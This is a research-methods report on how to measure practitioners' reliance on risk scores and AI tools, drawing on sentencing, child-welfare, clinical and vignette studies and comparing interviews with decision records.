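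Stevenson and Doleac found that the checklist had no detectable effect on the overall share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison, or on the length of their sentences. But it did change individual sentences. They became about 7 percent shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, and about 10 percent longer for the fifth with the highest. The tool could only recommend leniency, so judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason to be tougher. (The researchers had to estimate the scores for this analysis, because nobody had calculated any before 2002.)

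Virginia had introduced a separate tool for sex offenders a year earlier, and it could only recommend longer sentences. Sentences for rape became about 24 percent shorter afterward. Stevenson and Doleac suspect, as several judges had suggested to them, that a low score gave judges some protection from public anger over lenient sentences. Their data don't test this explanation, but the result shows that a tool can affect decisions in ways that a count of followed recommendations would miss.

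### Either side of a cutoff

A defendant who scores one point below Virginia's cutoff is much like one who scores one point above it, but only the first gets the tick. If judges treat the two very differently, the tick is probably the reason. Researchers call this method *regression discontinuity*, and in a simplified form the calculation is:

sentence = α + β₁ × score + β₂ × above + β₃ × (score × above) + error

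Here the score is the number of points from the cutoff, and "above" is 1 for defendants over it and 0 for the rest. β₁ and β₃ allow sentences to rise gradually with the score, at different rates on each side. β₂ is the jump at the cutoff, which is the effect of losing the recommendation.

Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. The comparison would fail if the prosecutors and probation officers who fill in the forms had adjusted points to get the result they wanted. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this. Scores didn't bunch suspiciously on one side of the cutoff, and defendants just above and just below it were similar in age, race, offence and recent convictions.

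Judges followed the recommendation for leniency in 44 percent of cases, but the jump at the cutoff suggests that they would have been lenient in many of these cases without the recommendation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a judge who imposes a short jail term instead of prison follows the recommendation but still incarcerates the defendant. The jump also applies only to defendants near the cutoff, who may be the ones judges were least sure about.

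### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Some of the Allegheny tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it could treat a family with a long history as having none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores, which let them compare the scores screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. Most of the displayed scores had been right or nearly right, but some had been far off.

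They then compared calls with similar displayed scores. If screeners had followed the displayed score blindly, they would have sent investigators equally often whatever the correct score was. The table shows the results for displayed scores from 11 to 15.

| Correct score | Screened in | Investigated families whom the county then accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than displayed | Almost 60% | More than half |
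| The same or lower | About 30% | 15% |

Screeners sent investigators about twice as often when the displayed score was too low. Social workers who visited these families were much more likely to open a case, which suggests the screeners had good reason to be concerned.

The results were less encouraging for scores that were too high. Screeners sent investigators to 66 percent of all families whose calls carried the "mandatory" label, and still to 57 percent of those whose label was a mistake. They were less likely to follow the label when it was wrong, even though going against it required a supervisor's approval. Below the highest range of scores, they sent investigators to families with inflated scores about as often as to families who correctly received the same scores. Some families with inflated scores may have been investigated because of a database error.

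The results don't establish that screeners recognised wrong scores. A screener who ignored the score and read every file would also send more investigators to families with a serious history, because the county's records still contained the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that screeners might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the facts it was using, which implies that they didn't discover it. The nine screeners who said they reported scores that looked inaccurate may well have done so, but apparently either the wrong scores didn't look wrong to them or nobody found the fault from their reports.

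Among calls that deserved the "mandatory" label, screeners sent investigators about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This is reassuring for the children, but it makes the rise from 58 to 71 percent hard to attribute to the displayed score. Perhaps the tool's arrival made screeners pay more attention to family histories in general. Some "correct" scores may also have included information that the county learned only after the call, such as a change of suspected perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores much less than the database fault did.

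They also warn against treating adherence as a measure of trust when the score is only one relevant factor.

The screeners' success in correcting scores that were too low may not carry over to other workplaces. They had learned to judge calls before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. They also describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The Allegheny screeners, by contrast, corrected the low errors.

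### What Virginia's judges say and what the courts recorded

Between November 2017 and January 2018, Monahan, Garrett and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to all 161 of Virginia's Circuit Court judges, and 85 replied. They first reported the results in *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* (2018). In *Judging Risk* (2020), Garrett and Monahan compared the answers with the state's sentencing records for the 2016 fiscal year.

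About half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the checklist's result when sentencing drug and property offenders, and about a third said they usually did. In the records, 42.2 percent of the defendants the checklist rated low-risk received an alternative sentence.

These figures are consistent because the survey asked about considering the result, not following it. A judge can consider a recommendation for probation in every case and reject it in most. Since 23.4 percent of higher-risk defendants received an alternative sentence without a recommendation, many low-risk defendants would presumably have received one anyway. If judges would have been at least as lenient with low-risk defendants as with the rest without the recommendation, it can account for at most 19 of the 42 percentage points.

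Virginia judges gave low-risk defendants an alternative sentence anywhere from 7 to 85 percent of the time. Their opinions in an anonymous survey also varied. One supported the checklist because it could only reduce sentences, while another wrote that they paid very little attention to the worksheets and didn't go to psychics either. Anonymity probably made the answers franker, since the state legislature decides whether the judges keep their jobs, but it also meant nobody could check whether the judges who said they considered the result were the ones who followed it.

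Researchers can compare the judges' explanations for rejecting the recommendation with other records. Seven in ten judges rated the local alternatives to imprisonment, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more alternatives would change how they sentenced. Garrett and Monahan report a substantial correlation between the treatment available in a district and how often its judges gave alternative sentences. This correlation supports what the judges said, though other differences between districts could also explain it. A researcher with only the sentencing records might have attributed the rejections to the judges' low opinion of the checklist.

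Some judges may not have had much of an opinion about the checklist. Metz, Monahan and colleagues interviewed 24 judges for *Risk and Resources* (2019) and found that some embraced it, while others did not know what it did or what it was based on. At the time, new judges' training on the checklist consisted of two slides.

The records also have gaps. More than 1,000 eligible defendants in 2016 had no checklist on file, and their cases were more likely to involve a written plea agreement. A judge who says she always considers the result may mean only that she does so when there is one. Stevenson and Doleac add that most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas and that the sentence is often part of the deal, so a sentence recorded under a judge's name may largely be a prosecutor's decision.

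### When an override only looks wrong

Researchers usually judge whether a practitioner was right to override a tool by looking at what happened afterwards. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) argue in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that this can be misleading, because the recorded outcome is often only a stand-in for what the practitioner cares about.

Virginia's checklist, for example, adds 13 points to a defendant's score for being under 30 but only 9 for five or more previous adult incarcerations. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the checklist, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, whereas it actually rose by 4. In the published version of their paper (2024), they describe such systematic departures as a sign that judges had other objectives.

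Suppose a judge gives probation to a 20-year-old with a high risk score, and he commits another crime. By the usual definition this is underreliance, since the prediction was right and the judge didn't act on it. But she may have believed the prediction and still thought that someone so young was less to blame for his original crime. Anyone using the records to measure reliance would then count her disagreement with the tool's purpose as underreliance, even though she agreed with its forecast.

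Guerdan and colleagues describe two further problems with outcomes. The decision may change the outcome, as when an investigator connects a family with help and the harm that a sound score of 19 had predicted never occurs. The decision may also determine which outcomes are observed. Allegheny County learns whether a visit would lead to services only if it sends someone, so the second column in the Allegheny table gives no information about families that screeners did not refer for a visit.

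### Review times

If a log records when a doctor opened an AI-written note and when she signed it, a very short time between the two can be strong evidence that she didn't read the whole note. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read, so a doctor who signs it four seconds after it first appears can't have read it in full. A long time is much weaker evidence that she checked the note carefully, because she may have left it open while she saw another patient.

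Even a short logged time may be misleading if the review happened elsewhere. A doctor who reads ten notes and then signs them all together could appear to have spent a second on each. Averages can also be misleading. If she spends two minutes on every tenth note and one second on each of the others, her average is about 13 seconds, which isn't close to the time she spent on any note. Researchers need to know how long each case took and what started and stopped the clock.

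In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied an AI scribe at 14 emergency departments in one American health system. They measured editing time from when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in a finished draft until she signed it, leaving out any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. If a clinician read the whole draft before typing or placing the cursor in it, that reading time was not counted.

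Kashiouris and colleagues also removed notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, treating them as implausible. Some of these may have been errors, but others may have been AI drafts that clinicians signed unchanged, which would be the most useful notes for studying overreliance.

Clinicians who wrote notes both with and without the scribe spent about the same time editing each kind, with a median difference of 0.17 minutes. In surveys, average perceived workload was 72 on a 100-point scale before the scribe arrived and 32 after. The work may have felt easier even though editing took about as long. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 answered the second. The two groups were mostly different people, and all 15 in the second used the scribe.

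### What counts as use

The same study gives three figures for how much clinicians used the scribe.

| What counts as use | Number | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician used the scribe at least once | 166 of 329 clinicians | 50.5% |
| A patient's visit produced at least one AI-assisted note | 42,610 visits | 16.4% |
| A note was AI-assisted | 26,583 of 315,242 notes | 8.6% |

The shares differ so much mainly because clinicians who tried the scribe didn't use it for most of their notes. The median user relied on it for 16.2 percent of them. A hospital deciding how many licences to buy would want the first figure, while one worried about AI errors in its records would want the third. If half the clinicians in a hospital survey said they used the scribe, that result would nearly match the first figure but be about six times the third.

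Some of the published counts can't be right. Dividing 26,583 by 315,242 gives 8.4 percent, not 8.6. More seriously, if every AI-assisted visit produced at least one AI-assisted note, there can't be more such visits than notes. Another table lists 880,063 conventional notes for the period after the main rollout, nearly three times the stated total for the whole study. Kashiouris and colleagues say their counts differ because they have different denominators, but this doesn't resolve these contradictions. The share of clinicians is the only one of the three figures without an obvious problem.

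Changing the denominator can also make use look much more common than it was. About a year after the rollout, 202 of 414 clinicians were still active users, and 77 percent of those 202 used the scribe for more than 40 percent of their notes. Elsewhere, the paper describes this group as 77 percent of the emergency clinicians, but it was about 38 percent of all 414.

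## Simulations and experiments

Workplace logs seldom record a practitioner's first opinion or show which advice was wrong. An experiment can provide both, because the researcher chooses the cases, decides who sees which advice and can plant errors. But experiments usually lack some of what makes the decision matter at work. The five designs below run from least to most realistic.

| Design | What the researcher controls | What she loses |
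|---|---|---|
| Written vignettes | Every fact in the case, and the advice | Consequences, and the work of gathering the facts |
| Historical cases decided again | Which past cases to use, and the advice | Consequences, and the chance to ask a patient or caller anything more |
| High-fidelity simulators | What happens, and when | Real danger, and the monotony of ordinary work |
| Planted errors in routine work | A few false cases among the real ones | The freedom to plant errors that could hurt someone |
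| Randomised trials on live cases | Who gets the tool | Control over the cases and over the tool's mistakes |

In a vignette study, the researcher has already selected the relevant facts. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave physicians four to six written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose a treatment. On a ward, a doctor would first have to find out most of those facts, or realise that she needed them.

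In a simulation, participants can do some of the work that leads up to a decision. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors held simulated consultations while an AI system made suggestions. The doctors were still gathering information, so a suggestion could affect what they asked next as well as what they concluded. Researchers can also record everything that happens in a simulator, which is how they learned that pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. But people in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong, so they may behave differently than they would at work.

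Planting a few false cases in ordinary work avoids much of that expectation. Airport security systems add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners spot them. A hospital could add old scans with deliberately wrong AI marks to a radiologist's queue, as long as nobody used her reports on them to treat a patient. Putting a wrong score on a real family's file would be much harder to justify, since it could leave a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study such errors in Allegheny County only because a fault had produced them.

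The most realistic study design isn't the best one for every question. A trial on live cases can show whether a tool helps, but it can't show whether users caught the tool's wrong scores if nobody knows which scores were wrong.

### Testing "I would notice if the AI were wrong"

Suppose a radiologist says she would notice if her AI tool were wrong. Her hospital could test this with 100 old scans whose diagnoses are now certain:

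1. Ask her how many of 20 wrong recommendations she would catch. She says 18.
2. Show her each scan and record her first answer (tumour or no tumour).
3. Show her the AI's advice, having made it wrong for 20 scans chosen at random.
4. Record her final answer.
5. Compare her final answers on those 20 scans with her prediction.

Here is an invented result.

| | AI right (80 scans) | AI wrong (20 scans) |
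|---|---|---|
| Her first answer was right | 64 | 16 |
| Her final answer was right | 72 | 11 |

She had predicted that she would end up with the right answer on 18 of the 20 scans, but she did so on 11. On five of the other nine, she gave up a correct first answer. On the remaining four, she had made the same mistake as the AI before she saw its advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that such cases don't show whether someone relied on the AI. They still count against her claim, because a hospital that depends on her to catch the AI's errors needs her to catch those too.

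Her overall accuracy still rose from 80 to 83 percent because she used the advice to correct eight of her own mistakes. She could truthfully tell an interviewer that the tool makes her better at her job while being wrong about how many of the tool's errors she catches.

The hospital needs the results from the 80 scans with correct advice to interpret those from the 20 with wrong advice. A radiologist who ignored the AI completely would have kept all 16 of her correct answers and looked vigilant. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found signs of this in an art task for non-experts, with 19 correct recommendations and five misleading ones. People who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −.42).

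One way to allow for this is to subtract the share of wrong advice a person follows from the share of correct advice they follow. The result is zero for someone who accepts everything or rejects everything. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system was right in 75 percent of trials. People in one condition followed 67.8 percent of its correct advice and 56.2 percent of its wrong advice, a difference of 11.6 points. People in another condition followed more of both (77.4 and 64.6 percent), so the difference was nearly the same, 12.8 points. Richer displays did not make people better at telling when the AI was right. Across the whole experiment, about two-thirds of the recommendations people overrode were correct.

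Asking the radiologist for a prediction may make her more alert. The hospital could ask several weeks earlier, among other questions, or ask half of its radiologists only afterwards and see whether they do worse than those asked beforehand. She might also notice an error and follow the advice anyway because she doubts herself. The hospital could ask her after each scan whether she thought the AI was wrong, though her answer would be another self-report.

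Even 20 errors are too few to measure her ability precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for 11 out of 20 runs from about 32 to 77 percent, so the result casts serious doubt on a prediction of 90 percent but doesn't establish much more. If the AI were wrong only once in 100 scans, she would have to read about 2,000 to encounter 20 errors. Experimenters therefore tend to make the advice wrong much more often than it would be at work, which may affect how carefully people check it.

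### The effect of recording a first answer

Recording the radiologist's first answer may change her final one. Having people decide before they see advice is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which Warren and colleagues describe as a way to make people consider the evidence for themselves. It could help the radiologist resist bad advice, either because she has thought harder or because she doesn't like to abandon an answer she has just typed. However, it had the opposite effect in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

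The sepsis experiment instead withheld the AI's advice from each physician on one case, chosen at random. Without the advice, physicians picked the best treatment in 47.1 percent of 225 decisions. Comparing this figure with their results on the cases with advice gives the average effect of the advice, without requiring physicians to answer before seeing it.

This gives only an average, so a researcher who wants to know how often doctors change their minds still needs their first answers. She could record first answers for a randomly chosen half of the doctors and check whether the two halves reach similar final decisions. If they do, she has less reason to worry that the recording affected their decisions.

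### Physicians given wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment much like the radiologist's test, but without the prediction. Forty-six physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They gave 736 answers each way, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 percent alone to 82.6 percent with the model.

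When a physician was wrong and the model was right, she adopted its answer 64.3 percent of the time. When she was right and the model was wrong, she kept her own answer 64.6 percent of the time, so about one time in three she gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. (The confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 51 to 78 percent.)

The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether a citation supported the model's answer.

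| | Without a supporting citation | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct answer when first wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |

The questions on which the model gave citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. But a doctor who tells an interviewer that she would catch a wrong answer by looking for a source may be describing the situation in which these physicians deferred to the model most often.

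The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were less accurate when they saw wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked, and for each one they saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

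Part of each of these drops may come from losing the help of correct advice, rather than from the harm of wrong advice. In Jussupow and colleagues' study, that loss accounted for more than a third of the drop among novices.

Other specialists may hardly respond to advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* also included a professional dermatology task, in which misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51 to 44 percent. Participants kept their own correct answers 85 percent of the time when the advice was wrong, but they took correct advice only 10 percent of the time when their own answers were wrong. They resisted bad advice largely because they took little advice of any kind. Because results differ this much, a hospital can't rely on a general figure for how often clinicians rely too much on AI and would have to test its own staff with its own tool.

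### Dutch civil servants and an algorithm's advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three vignette experiments in the Netherlands, where parents and other lay people can sit on school boards. Participants acted as board members who could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. The researchers told everyone that the scores were 95 percent accurate, but told some participants that an algorithm had produced them and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

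The table shows how many of them followed the score and dismissed the teacher who had the lowest one.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. Civil servants were less likely to follow the score if they thought it came from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no sign of automation bias, by which they mean following an algorithm more readily than a human expert. By this definition, someone who followed both blindly would not show the bias.

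The low percentages also don't show that participants judged well. The participants had reason to think the score was nearly always right, but nothing in the case established that the personnel officer was too. Some of them may have shown algorithm aversion.

The second and third experiments also tested *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typically Dutch one. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed this teacher when the name was Moroccan and 8.6 percent when it was Dutch.

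This is fairly weak evidence. The difference is statistically significant only with a one-sided test (p = .042), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had, however, registered that prediction in advance. Most of the gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores (12.9 versus 6.2 percent). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced them, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. The experiment was too small to establish that the two gaps differ, but it provides little evidence about algorithms in particular.

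Among civil servants of Dutch descent, the pattern reversed. They dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name 5 percent of the time and the one with the Dutch name 8.3 percent. They answered the survey in February 2021, just after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

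Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They acknowledge that some may only have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially since the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. The 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm's score about as often as the consultants' score (6.9 versus 8.8 percent, not a significant difference). This is consistent with the scandal having made the others wary, but it doesn't show whether their wariness was sincere, because people who hadn't connected the scandal with algorithms had less reason both to distrust the score and to worry about how trusting it would look.

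### Whether deciding a vignette is a kind of self-report

The researchers tested whether the civil servants discriminate by having them choose a teacher and comparing the choices of people who had seen different names. This avoids two of the main problems with interviews. Participants don't need to know what influenced them, because the researchers can calculate it, and they don't need to remember anything. But a participant who guesses what the study is about can still choose the answer that makes her look good.

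A vignette is closer to a self-report when the answer is partly a prediction of the practitioner's own behaviour. A child welfare worker who is asked "Would you send an investigator to this family?" may sincerely expect to send one, but not do it when she has a full queue and a supervisor who disagrees. A radiologist who reads an old scan and answers "tumour" is making a judgement about the scan, which can be right or wrong, with the same skill she uses at work. The Dutch experiments are closer to the child welfare example, since their questions had no right answer and no teacher lost her job as a result.

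Researchers can test whether such answers predict real decisions. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers about hypothetical immigrants with the results of real votes on whether to grant citizenship, to see whether the same applicant characteristics won or lost support in both. The survey results matched the votes very well. The best design showed people two immigrants side by side, and its estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

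Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, got a much less encouraging result for hiring. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded which applicants were invited. Eight weeks later, they showed the same employers nearly identical applicants in a survey, which 480 completed. The survey poorly predicted the effects of an applicant's ethnic origin or unfinished degree on invitations.

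Forster and Neugebauer expected better results for the unfinished degree, since employers have little reason to hide their views about it. They also expected results to improve when they left out people who tended to give flattering or careless answers. Neither expectation held, so a wish to look good is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Perhaps employers choose differently when someone will actually turn up for the interview. Only 16 percent of the employers completed the survey, though they resembled the rest in size and location.

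Studies comparing people's direct answers with their behaviour also got different results for voting and hiring. The reason may be that a voter answering a survey does almost what she does at the polls, reading a few facts and saying yes or no, while a recruiter at work has colleagues, deadlines and other applicants to consider. If so, vignettes should predict behaviour better for a radiologist who reads scans alone than for a call screener who has to balance a family's risk against her agency's capacity. This is only a guess from two studies, neither of which involved AI.

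Even the successful comparison concerned how much a characteristic changes people's support, and a survey can estimate this effect accurately but still be wrong about the overall level of support. An experiment might therefore show correctly that citations make doctors more likely to follow wrong advice without showing how often doctors follow such advice on a ward.

### How work differs from the experiment

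Practitioners have less time to check each recommendation at work than in an experiment. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that earlier reviews identified mental overload as the main obstacle to checking automated advice, and found more undue trust where the advice was harder to check. Participants who review one case at a time without interruptions may catch errors that they would miss when busy at work.

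The share of wrong advice also matters. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong, and a radiologist who notices a few such errors may start to check more carefully. Romeo and Conti report that people often fail to examine advice critically when they think a system is highly reliable, so users could be more likely to miss each error if a tool is wrong only once in 500 cases. But someone who has used a tool for years may know what kind of mistake it tends to make, which participants can't learn in a one-hour experiment.

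Higher stakes and accountability could make practitioners rely on AI more or less than participants in experiments do, so researchers can't assume that an experiment overstates or understates reliance. A doctor might check the AI's advice more carefully when a patient's life depends on it, or she might follow it because ignoring it would look bad in court. A call screener who thinks a high score is wrong may need her supervisor's permission to override it, while a participant in a vignette study only has to click a different button.

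### A trial on live child-protection cases

Grimon and Mills tested a tool on real decisions. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county, where about 30 percent of reported families get a visit from an investigator. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Grimon and Mills randomised whole households, so siblings were in the same group, and a family that was reported again stayed in its original group.

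Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the new reports. If a family was in the treatment group, a team member could look up the score, which predicted from the family's history how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. Managers encouraged this but didn't require it. The teams wrote down the score in 73 percent of the cases where one was available. Grimon and Mills treat this as a minimum for how often teams looked at the score, because a team could look at it without recording it.

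Children in the treatment group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, which is 0.034 fewer per child than the control group's average of 0.166. This estimate is uncertain (p = .068), and its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 43 percent fewer to 2 percent more. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = .046). Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds in advance, but not the method of combining them.

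A technical problem during the trial gives some further evidence that the benefit came from seeing the score. For 11 percent of the children in the treatment group, workers tried to see the score but the system was temporarily unavailable. These children fared about as well as the control group.

The teams didn't achieve this by following the scores. They didn't investigate more families than before, or more families with high scores. In both groups, a family's chance of being investigated barely depended on its score. A researcher who measured reliance by how often decisions matched the scores would have concluded that the tool made almost no difference.

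But the teams chose different families. Among children they decided not to investigate, those in the treatment group later did better on the hospital index by 0.06 standard deviations, though this estimate is also uncertain. Among children they investigated, investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of cases in the treatment group, compared with 6 percent in the control group. The teams seem to have become better at telling which families needed a visit.

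As in Allegheny County, there were good reasons not to follow the score every time. The score left out the current allegation, which might not legally amount to abuse or neglect. And 30 percent of the children with the highest score had been the subject of an investigation within the past year, so another one might not have helped them much.

To find out how the score helped, Grimon and Mills compared the notes that teams typed during their discussions. Teams that could see the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, so workers could focus more on what had changed.

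This is plausible, and the notes have an advantage over interviews because the workers wrote them before anyone knew how the children would fare. But only one member of each team typed them, so they don't show what the others thought. The differences are also small, and the first could be due to chance (p = .059). A worker might also type "prior" simply because she was explaining a high score.

Notes can also fail to reveal an influence. The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot with real patients, then had a program guess from doctors' notes which consultations the chatbot had assisted. The program did little better than chance, which the paper calls compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor could change her diagnosis because of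 a chatbot and still write it up in her usual way. Grimon and Mills also had a program guess, from the topics in the notes, whether a team could see the score. The program's result was 0.55, where 0.5 is pure guessing, even though the score seems to have changed which families the teams investigated.

The results may not hold for a call screener who works alone. The Colorado workers decided in groups, knew what information the score was based on, and had details of the current allegation that the tool lacked. Grimon and Mills think these conditions may have been important to the tool's success. The law also prevented them from testing decisions based on the score alone, so they could only estimate the results of such decisions.

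The same workers dealt with both groups of families, so they may have learned something from the scores and applied it to families whose scores they couldn't see. If so, the trial would understate the tool's benefit. In interviews, workers said they had not consciously changed how they handled the control group. Grimon and Mills call this evidence anecdotal, and the workers could have changed their habits without noticing.

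## Combining interviews with evidence of behaviour

The records of the Colorado trial could neither confirm nor refute the workers' claim that they had not changed their habits. When researchers have both an account and a record of the same work, the two often differ. The practitioner may be mistaken, but there are three other possible explanations.

| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The report and the record measure different things | Write down exactly what each one counts, then recalculate the record to match the question that people answered |
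| They cover different people or periods | Repeat the comparison with only the people and dates that appear in both |
| The record is incomplete or wrong | Watch a few cases from start to finish, compare them with what the system stored, and ask the people who keep the records |
| The report is wrong | Compare the person's account of one case with evidence about that case that she didn't supply |

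Running the tests in this order makes sense because a gap is good evidence of misreporting only after the other explanations have failed. The same gap can also have more than one explanation.

### Disagreements at the Allegheny hotline

Each of the four explanations applies somewhere at the Allegheny hotline. Kawakami and colleagues visited it twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and asked the people they observed to think aloud while making decisions.

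One screener said she often agreed with the score but that it never changed her recommendation. The county's 61 percent agreement rate for the automatic screen-in flag is consistent with her account, because staff can agree with a score without relying on it. Agreement rates can also differ because they count different things. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors screened out 21 percent of the children whom the tool flagged, which implies 79 percent agreement over much the same period. But that figure counts children and uses scores that the county recalculated later, so some staff never saw the flag they are counted as agreeing with.

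In 2018, nine screeners said they told a supervisor when a score looked inaccurate. Three years later, some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they had stopped sending feedback about scores because the replies were unhelpful or even hostile. Both accounts could be true, since they come from different years and telling a supervisor is different from typing a complaint into the tool's feedback box.

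The county's records are too incomplete to measure reliance fully. They assign each call to one screener and one supervisor, but staff overhear each other's calls and discuss puzzling scores across their desks. If a colleague talks a screener out of following a score of 19, the file shows only her decision. One worker mentioned entering fewer allegations if too many would raise the score unfairly. A worker who does this has influenced the score before deciding whether to agree with it.

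The clearest case of a mistaken report comes from a screener whom Kawakami and colleagues call C1. C1 said the score had never changed a recommendation. But while a researcher watched, C1 planned to screen a family out, then saw a high score and recommended screening them in. C1 explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the level that triggers the automatic flag.

If C1 made the general statement before this call, it may have been true at the time. C1 may also have meant that the score had never changed their opinion of a family, since in this case they seem to have changed only their recommendation. But C1 said "recommendation", so the simplest explanation is that they underestimated the score's influence. The log would have recorded a high score and a matching recommendation, so nobody could have discovered the change without watching.

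One such case is weak evidence about how often scores change decisions, because the researchers saw the screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool. If the score changed one of the seven, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from less than 1 percent to 58 percent.

### Adding the decision records

The study by Cheng and colleagues shares most of its authors with the one by Kawakami and colleagues, and evidently drew on the same visits, which Cheng and colleagues date to July 2021. They added the county's records of decisions about children reported between August 2016 and May 2018 to find out whether workers using the tool had treated Black and white children more equally than the tool alone would have. They assumed that if the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

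Shortly before the researchers presented their paper, county analysts told them that they had the wrong data. The field that identified each child contained errors, and the county used a different method than the researchers did to exclude families it was already working with. The team repeated its calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The number of entries for the period when the tool was in use fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

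| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated, before and after the tool arrived | 52.5%, 61.8% | 50.5%, 50.2% |
| White children investigated, before and after | 41.2%, 52.8% | 42.7%, 43.1% |
| Gap between the two groups before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Gap with workers using the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Gap if the tool had decided alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
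| Accuracy of workers using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |

(A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the county later placed the child in foster care within two years or received another report within two months. A decision not to investigate counted as accurate if neither happened.)

The main finding, that the tool alone would have produced a much larger racial gap, held up. But the apparent rise in investigations disappeared, which fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that the share of calls investigated had stayed at about 45 percent. The tool also went from more accurate than the workers to slightly less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show which was better.

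Cheng and colleagues also write that workers used the tool in a way that reduced its disparities, which is harder to accept. In the corrected data, the gap in investigation rates between the two groups of children was 7.8 points before the tool arrived and 7.1 afterwards. Workers could have produced nearly the same result by ignoring the tool and deciding as they always had, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. The gap also isn't necessarily unfair, because the two groups may differ in how much danger they face.

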